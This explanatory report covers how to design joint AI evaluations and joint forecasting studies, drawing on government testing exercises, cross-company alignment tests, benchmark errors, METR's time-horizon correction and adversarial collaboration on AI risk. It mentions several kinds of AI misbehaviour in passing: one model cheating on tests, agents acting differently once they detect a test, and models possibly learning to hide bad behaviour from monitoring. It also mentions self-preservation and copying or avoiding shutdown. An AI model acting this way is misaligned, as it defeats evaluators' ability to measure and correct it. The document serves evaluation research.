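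Tests of *agents*, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks, involve a similar compromise. Simulated tools prevent an agent from sending real emails or moving real money, but the agent may detect that the situation is artificial and behave differently. Sol's cheating suggests that a model that can find weaknesses in a test may also find them in the barriers around it, so someone other than the test's designer should try to break the barriers before the test begins.

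The agreement should name the people who can stop a study and the events that require them to stop it, such as an agent contacting an outside system. It should also say how to score the interrupted attempt. If the testers discard it as invalid, the results will omit the most worrying behaviour in the study. No party should be able to stop the study because it dislikes the results so far, which is another reason to withhold results from all parties until the end.

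### When governments test together

Government institutes have practised joint testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. An earlier exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third exercise tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes what the institutes agreed on and what went wrong. The institutes cared more about learning how to test than about the scores.

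For the cybersecurity tests, the British, European and Australian offices ran two models on two public sets of tasks. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, the same tools and a budget of 2.5 million *tokens*, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Then they changed one setting at a time.

These sensitivity runs prevented at least one wrong conclusion, which was that one model's token budget was too small for the harder set. The model had used up its budget in about 81 percent of its failed attempts there, but doubling the budget hardly improved its success rate because it was using the tokens on unproductive approaches.

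A model's *temperature* controls how random its answers are. The institutes agreed on a baseline temperature of 0.7 for both models, but using the same temperature did not make them equally random. At high temperatures, one model got worse while the other hardly changed, probably because the second had additional settings that limited randomness. A specification for such a study should list every sampling setting, including those the testers leave at their default values.

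The parties also need to explain their choice of how many attempts to allow. One model solved 45 of the 79 easier tasks in some attempts but not in others. If attempts are independent and a model succeeds in 30 percent of them, someone who can try ten times has a 97 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7¹⁰). For an attacker who would be caught after one failure, the 30 percent figure is more relevant, so the parties have to decide which attacker they are worried about.

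### Who decides whether an agent behaved safely

The other half of the exercise tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Singapore ran the tests, and the institutes translated the tasks and scored the results in nine languages, including English. Scorers had written definitions of passing and failing but still disagreed about borderline cases, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. When a case was unclear, some scorers chose "pass" or "fail" and others marked it as impossible to judge.

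AI models also scored the agents. Depending on the language, one AI judge disagreed with the human scorers on 15 to 36 percent of the tasks, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. Sometimes an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. The human scorers failed the agent because it had partly complied, but some AI judges passed it because it had not finished the task.

Seah and colleagues' pass rate can also mislead. They divided passes by all tasks, including those that nobody could judge because of a technical failure. If an agent passes 60 of 156 tasks and technical failures prevent anyone from judging 30 others, it has passed 38 percent of all tasks but 48 percent of those that people could judge. An agent could also fail an ordinary task because it couldn't operate the tools, so a low safety score could mean that the agent was dangerous or merely incompetent. Separate scores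 for each kind of task, and for technical failures, would make the results clearer.

The Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes (2026) followed up with a joint evaluation of how agents handle sensitive data in everyday tasks. They suggested that humans and AI judges may score a task differently because opinions about the task and its context differ. To reduce such differences, the parties can separately score twenty sample transcripts before the main test, discuss every disagreement and add their decisions to the scoring rule.

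### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models and published the results on the same day. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic turned off some of the safeguards outside the models and tested for tendencies such as flattering users, self-preservation and helping with misuse, as well as the ability to undermine safety tests. OpenAI (2025) likewise ran its own internal tests on Anthropic's models.

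The companies had agreed on whose models to test and when to publish, but each used its own tests. A rival's tests may find problems that a developer's own tests miss. But if one report describes more misbehaviour than the other, the reason could be a worse model or a harsher test. To compare the models, each company would have to run its tests on both companies' models with the same settings. By the time the reports came out, OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-5.

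### Errors in the test itself

An error in a shared set of tasks affects everyone who uses it, however carefully they run the test. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a further check, Epoch released a second version on 12 June. The change log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42 percent of the original 350.

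*The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that all the models scored higher on the corrected problems, but their ranking stayed similar. An error that affects all models about equally distorts a comparison between them less than a judgment of whether one meets a fixed threshold. Suppose the parties agree to act if a model solves 60 of 100 problems, and the answer key is wrong for 30 of them. A model that can solve 75 of the problems will score only about 53, and the parties will wrongly conclude that it is below the threshold.

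Broken tasks usually lower a model's score, so in a test of dangerous capabilities they make the model look safer than it is. A developer that wants to release the model has little reason to report them. The parties should therefore pay someone to look for them. This person could have a human solve each task beforehand, read the transcripts of failed attempts, and check the answer key whenever several models independently give the same answer and it is marked wrong.

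Transcripts from the joint government exercise showed that one task's instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search of the transcripts found signs of faults, such as missing files or failed connections, in 40 percent of one model's failed cases but only 13 percent of the other's. These faults did not necessarily cause the failures, since other approaches were often possible, but faults that affect one model more than another can distort a comparison between them.

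When the parties correct a test, they should keep the old version, as Epoch did, and rerun the earlier models on the new one. They can rerun those models only if the developers have kept them available.

### Who can rerun a secret test

Outsiders can't rerun the whole test, because some of its tasks have to be kept secret. Publishing them would make the test easiest to check, but developers might then train their models on the tasks, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would rise without the models becoming more capable in general. Tasks about weapons may also be dangerous to publish. The parties therefore have to decide who can check which parts of the test.

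They can publish everything except the tasks. ARC Prize publishes its testing software. Epoch AI has released 12 of its 338 problems so that readers can see how the test works, but readers can learn little from them about errors in the other 326. Hong and colleagues published their analysis code and registered plans. Someone with the data could rerun their calculations, but would need another 150 novices to repeat the trial.

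A second evaluator can check the secret tasks by rerunning the test on the same frozen version of the model, under a confidentiality agreement. Where possible, the developer should not hold the tasks. FrontierMath does not meet this standard, because OpenAI helped pay for it and has exclusive access to some of the problems. A neutral organisation could keep the tasks and run them on the developer's model, though the developer would have to trust it not to leak the model's secrets.

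Outside evaluators also depend on developers for information. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and to a "railfree" version of the model, and told METR about incidents inside the company. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its report. METR says it changed no conclusions in response to OpenAI's review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

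Some checks require even more access. METR worries that training could teach a model to hide bad behaviour from a company's monitoring system, and says a test before release cannot rule this out without deep access to internal systems. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to accept *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company. These evaluators could rerun a test on the real model without taking the model or the company's secrets outside.

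The evaluators' usefulness will depend on their contracts. An evaluator would have little more independence than an employee if the company could dismiss them after a bad report or if they needed its permission to publish one. The contract could have the company pay through an intermediary, fix the evaluator's term in advance, and let a neutral reviewer decide which details are too dangerous or too confidential to publish. It should also let the evaluator give the full report to a government institute, even if the public receives a shorter one.

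## Designing a joint forecasting study

Forecasters who disagree about 2030 or 2100 can run a study together, but they first have to agree on how someone will eventually determine who was right. They have no outcomes to count yet, unlike the organisers of the trial with biology novices, who could count the successes when it ended after eight weeks.

### What opposing forecasters can agree on

Two people who disagree about when AI will take over programming need a shared definition of that event. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses the milestone of an *automated coder*, meaning AI so good that a company developing it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

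No company is likely to make that choice in public, so the two forecasters also need a *resolution rule*, which specifies what evidence will settle the question, who will judge it and when. For example, they might choose "METR publishes a time horizon of at least 167 hours by the end of 2028". For a skilled person, 167 hours is about a month of work.

This rule could easily give the wrong answer. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, carries a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR also doesn't measure every model, and the tracker lists GPT-5.5 among those without a figure. If nobody builds longer tests, the question will resolve as "no" however good AI becomes. The forecasters could name a second evaluator, or agree to cancel the question if nobody can measure this reliably. They should also decide how to treat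 cheating, which made a huge difference to METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Ordinary words can cause as much confusion as numbers. "An AI system copies itself without help" could mean that it starts a second copy on a server it has rented, or that it breaks into a guarded data centre with the specialised hardware it needs. Two forecasters could give different answers because one thinks the first is likely and the other thinks the second is unlikely, without disagreeing about either.

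Forecasts also depend on what governments do. Suppose both forecasters give a 60 percent chance of an automated coder by 2030 if governments leave AI companies alone, and 20 percent if they impose strict limits. One forecaster gives strict limits a 25 percent chance, so her overall forecast is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50 percent. The other gives them a 75 percent chance and gets 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 20 = 30 percent. They agree about the technology, but they would discover this only by forecasting under each condition separately.

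A joint forecasting study also needs a common cut-off date for data. A METR employee made forecasts for 2026 on 14 January, when the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours. On 20 February, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon was more than twice as long. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), the employee already considered the software forecasts much too conservative. Two forecasters whose data ended a month apart could have disagreed simply because only one of them had seen the Opus 4.6 result.

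### Adversarial collaboration

Scientists who disagree sometimes design a test together to settle the matter. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues call this *adversarial collaboration* in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. For example, *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes and colleagues, 2025) tested three rival hypotheses about how political ideology affects people's willingness to change their beliefs when they see evidence. The collaborators registered two studies in advance and recruited 6,181 people in the United States.

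Scholars seldom give up their theories after an adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34 percent said that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said that nobody's had, and 41 percent gave more complicated answers. Some had learned when their own idea held and when their opponent's did. One respondent objected that scientists' prior beliefs were not relevant to science.

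Bowes and colleagues could collect their data as soon as they had agreed on the design. Forecasters have to wait for their data, so they look for questions that will be resolved sooner and whose answers should change their views about the later questions. A *crux* is a question whose answer would bring the disagreeing sides' forecasts closer together.

### The 2023 collaboration on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, used this approach in April and May 2023. In a tournament it had run the year before, AI experts gave a much higher probability of AI causing human extinction this century than *superforecasters*, people with very accurate records on earlier questions. Months of discussion had persuaded hardly anyone.

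Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results of the follow-up in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 "sceptics" (nine superforecasters and two experts) and 11 "concerned" experts. For eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

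The forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that would keep the world's population below one million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. The definition was clear enough for them all to forecast the same event. But if a collapse began in 2090, nobody could confirm in 2100 that it would last a million years.

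| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |

The concerned group's median fell by five points, but not necessarily because of the sceptics. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

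Critics of the earlier tournament suggested that the two sides hadn't talked long enough or hadn't understood each other. Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against this, because participants could summarise the other side's arguments well. But the study was small, and its funder, Open Philanthropy, helped find the concerned experts. People chosen partly because they disagree strongly may also be unusually hard to persuade.

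The groups agreed on more than their forecasts for 2100 suggest. Both expected AI to outperform humans at more than 95 percent of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median chances of 90 percent among sceptics and 88 percent among the concerned. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30 percent chance and the concerned a 40 percent chance of very bad outcomes from AI, which here also included a halving of the population or very low well-being. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing, which questions about 2100 alone would not have revealed.

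### How a crux can narrow a disagreement

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to a real demonstration. The concerned group would worry less if years went by without one.

Here is an invented example with similar views:

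| | Concerned | Sceptic | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 40% | 10% | |
| Forecast of catastrophe if they do | 32% | 5.5% | 26.5 |
| Forecast of catastrophe if they don't | 12% | 0.5% | 11.5 |
| Forecast today | 20% | 1% | 19 |

Today's forecasts follow from the other rows. For the concerned forecaster, 0.4 × 32 + 0.6 × 12 = 20. She expects the gap between the two forecasts to be 0.4 × 26.5 + 0.6 × 11.5 = 17.5 points once the answer is known, and the sceptic expects 0.1 × 26.5 + 0.9 × 11.5 = 13 points. Both expect a smaller gap than today's, because each thinks the other is more likely to be surprised. But if the evaluators find the abilities, the gap will widen to 26.5 points.

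If both people gave the same chance of a discovery, neither could expect the gap between their forecasts to shrink. Each person's two conditional forecasts have to average out to that person's forecast today, so the average gap would be at least 19 points. People looking for cruxes should therefore look for events to which they give different probabilities, because an event that both give a 50% chance may change their minds a lot without bringing them closer together.

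In the real study, answering the question about dangerous abilities would have narrowed a typical disagreement from 22.7 points to about 21.5, a reduction of only 5 percent. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress, which people often argue about, were not strong cruxes either.

Part of the reason is that the two groups were uncertain about different things. The concerned participants' most informative questions were mostly about whether researchers could make AI do what people want, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Research on one group's questions might not change the other group's views at all. For both groups, a highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds, perhaps because people they trust would do so only if something important had happened.

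### The institute's later panel work

The institute now surveys a panel of experts repeatedly. Its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI better than the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

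The 2050 date is conditional, so it would be misleading to report this as "experts expect AGI by 2050". Somebody with exactly these views would give only a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050. Letting the panel judge when AGI has arrived avoids the need for a perfect test, but a change in the panel's membership could change the answer.

The answer options matter too. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises a question that offered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios of AI progress by the end of 2030, with no option to reject all three. A respondent who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes would still have to choose it, so readers would overestimate how much progress that person expected. If opposing forecasters had written the question together, one of them would probably have asked for a fourth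 option.

### Two forecasters with one model

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project share a model but make separate forecasts. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. A median of mid-2028 means Kokotajlo thinks the milestone is as likely to come after that date as before it.

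Kokotajlo and Lifland had both assumed that time horizons doubled every 5.5 months. After seeing new models and METR's updated tests, Kokotajlo changed this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, measured at an 80 percent success rate, from three years to one.

The difference in doubling times probably explains only a small part of the two-year gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts. If an automated coder were ten doublings away, the extra half a month per doubling would add five months to Lifland's date. A reader asked in a comment on the update what explained the rest, but the update doesn't break the gap down by cause. Kokotajlo and Lifland could find out by changing one setting at a time from Kokotajlo's value to Lifland's, as the orchard modellers did with price and levy.

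The model also can't include everything the forecasters base their judgments on. They mention the growing popularity of coding agents, the rapid growth of Anthropic's revenue and predictions from researchers at AI companies, to which they give limited weight. Because they are colleagues who discuss the same evidence, their agreement on a model is less informative than agreement between opponents would be.

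Visitors to the model's website can enter their own values, but most will see the defaults first. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) responded to news articles that had misunderstood the group's forecasts. They also changed the website's defaults from Lifland's values to Kokotajlo's to reduce confusion. In a study between opponents, the website could open with both sets of results side by side, so that visitors don't mistake one side's values for a joint forecast.

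The group also keeps changing the model itself. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, reports slightly shorter timelines and improved modelling. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a METR researcher has also published a simplified version. A simplified version can show whether the result depends on the details, but it is not an independent rebuild and may contain the same mistakes.

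### The doubling time matters more than the starting point

A much simpler model is enough to show which assumptions forecasters should negotiate first. If time horizons double at a steady rate, the number of days until they grow from H₀ to H is:

days = doubling time × log₂(H ÷ H₀)

An increase from 12 hours to 167 hours is log₂(167/12), or about 3.8 doublings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times, depending on how far back the trend goes.

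| Start of the trend | Doubling time in days | Days from 12 to 167 hours | Extra days if the starting point is 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 88.6 | 337 | 29 |
| 2023 | 130.8 | 497 | 42 |
| 2019 | 196.5 | 746 | 63 |

Changing the doubling time can add 410 days, while lowering the starting point from 12 to 9.6 hours adds at most 63. The forecasters should therefore begin with the doubling time and ask whether progress since 2024 is a better guide to the next two years than the longer trend.

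The participants also have to agree on the target. Lowering it from three years to one, as Kokotajlo did, removes log₂(3), or about 1.6, doublings. At four months per doubling, this brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

These figures are only an illustration, because METR calculated the doubling times in January 2026, before it corrected a mistake in its time horizons in March. The correction lowered the figures for recent models more than those for older models, so it should have made the doubling times slightly longer. For example, lowering the last point of a two-year trend by 20 percent and leaving the first unchanged would increase a doubling time of 88.6 days to about 92.

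### METR's correction

To estimate a time horizon, METR gives a model about 230 tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to its success rate:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The time horizon h is the value of t at which p is one half. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

METR meant to choose the h and β that best fitted the results, but its program also subtracted a penalty, β², which favoured flatter curves. Statisticians often use penalties to stop a model from fitting noise, but METR had no good reason to use one here. For a strong model, which succeeds at most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50 percent at a longer task length, so the program overestimated the time horizon. For weak models, it tended to underestimate it.

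On 3 March 2026, METR reduced the penalty to a negligible size. Recent models' time horizons fell by up to 20 percent, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 14 hours 30 minutes, the earlier figure recorded by Wikipedia, to 11 hours 59 minutes. Time horizons at an 80 percent success rate generally rose, because the penalty had made every curve too flat.

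METR explained the mistake in a note but didn't say who found it or how. That would have been useful to know, because anyone who reran METR's published code and data would have got the same wrong figures.

Alexander Barry, who wrote the note, tested other reasonable choices, and some of them mattered more than the mistake. When he left out the tasks METR had made public, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Starting the simple formula from that figure would add between 65 and 145 days. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

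In another test, he counted Opus 4.6 as succeeding at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were better. The few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve, just as the penalty had. Parties who agree to use a published number like this one should also agree on the method behind it, including how it handles surprising results.

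### What outsiders found in the AI 2027 model

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, in April 2025. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. They wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, so it was not a joint forecast that every event would happen on schedule.

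A timelines model accompanied the scenario. One of its options let time horizons grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, all the doublings that will ever happen take:

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10T

With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal examined the model's code and pointed out that this assumption largely determined the result, whatever the starting time horizon. If a superhuman coder is 15 doublings away, it arrives after about 36 months with accelerating growth. If today's AI could only do tasks a thousand times shorter, it would need ten more doublings. Those would add only 6 months with accelerating growth, but 45 months with a steady doubling time of 4.5 months. He also found places where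 the code did not match the written description.

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He accepted that titotal had found some mistakes and unclear explanations, promised to fix most of them and gave him a $500 reward. But he still argued that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and that publishing a rough model had been reasonable. He first wrote that the criticisms would not move their median much, then edited his reply to say they might.

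His defence has some merit, since a forecaster can have good reasons beyond the data for expecting acceleration. But the model was still misleading for readers who assumed its date came mainly from measurements of AI. A sensitivity run with an absurdly low starting point would have shown how little those measurements affected the date.

Newer data haven't settled whether growth is accelerating. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an outside analyst fitted four growth curves to METR's public results and found that all four matched past data about equally well. The fourth, which levels off, almost never reached the targets below.

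| Growth curve | One-month time horizon | 125-year time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Accelerating (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 |

The curves differ by ten months for the nearer target and by more than two and a half years for the more distant one. Forecasters who can't agree on a curve can still agree to run each of them and to check in 2028 which has been most accurate.

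The analyst also claimed that METR's 80 percent time horizons were about ten times too long, because METR ignored how much difficulty varies between tasks of the same length. METR researchers replied that their method partly captured this variation, and the analyst withdrew his description of the method. A statistician working with METR had built a similar model and found 80 percent time horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected the results differed because his model separated tasks that somebody had timed from tasks whose length METR had only estimated. Outsiders could find a hidden choice because METR had published its data, but the data did not show which result was right.

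### What to keep until the answers arrive

Rerunning a forecasting model on the day it comes out can show whether the stated growth rate and target give the stated date, but the growth rate itself can only be checked over time.

Even then, one outcome is weak evidence of who forecasts better. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 40 percent chance and another gives it 10 percent. A common measure of accuracy, the *Brier score*, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, the first forecaster scores 0.36 and the second scores 0.81. But events with a 10 percent chance do happen, so the second forecaster may just have been unlucky. The two need dozens of questions before they can tell whose probabilities are better, which is another reason to include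 many that resolve within a year or two. A forecast of extinction by 2100 couldn't be scored if extinction happened, because nobody would be left to score it.

In the meantime, people forget what they predicted and why, and websites and software change. The study's organisers should keep:

- the exact wording of each question, its resolution rule and every later clarification
- each person's forecasts, with their dates, conditions and reasons
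- the frozen model, each side's settings and a copy of the data it used
- the software needed to run the model, including any separate libraries
- the old results after every correction, with the reason for the change and how somebody found the mistake

The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* archive contains the analysis code and participants' forecasts under aliases, so anyone can recalculate the value of each crux. But the calculations require the institute's library, which users have to download from a separate page. If somebody changes or deletes the library before 2030, the archive may give different results or stop working, so storing a copy with the data would be safer. METR still shows the results of its original test suite beside the current ones and lists each change with its date, including the March correction.

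The study also needs someone available to judge the answers. When participants in the 2023 study wrote their question about dangerous abilities, METR was still called ARC Evals. By the time the report came out, it had become a separate organisation with a new name. The question allowed for "a similar group", so the change did not invalidate it. A study that runs until 2030 should name a second judge and set aside money to pay them.
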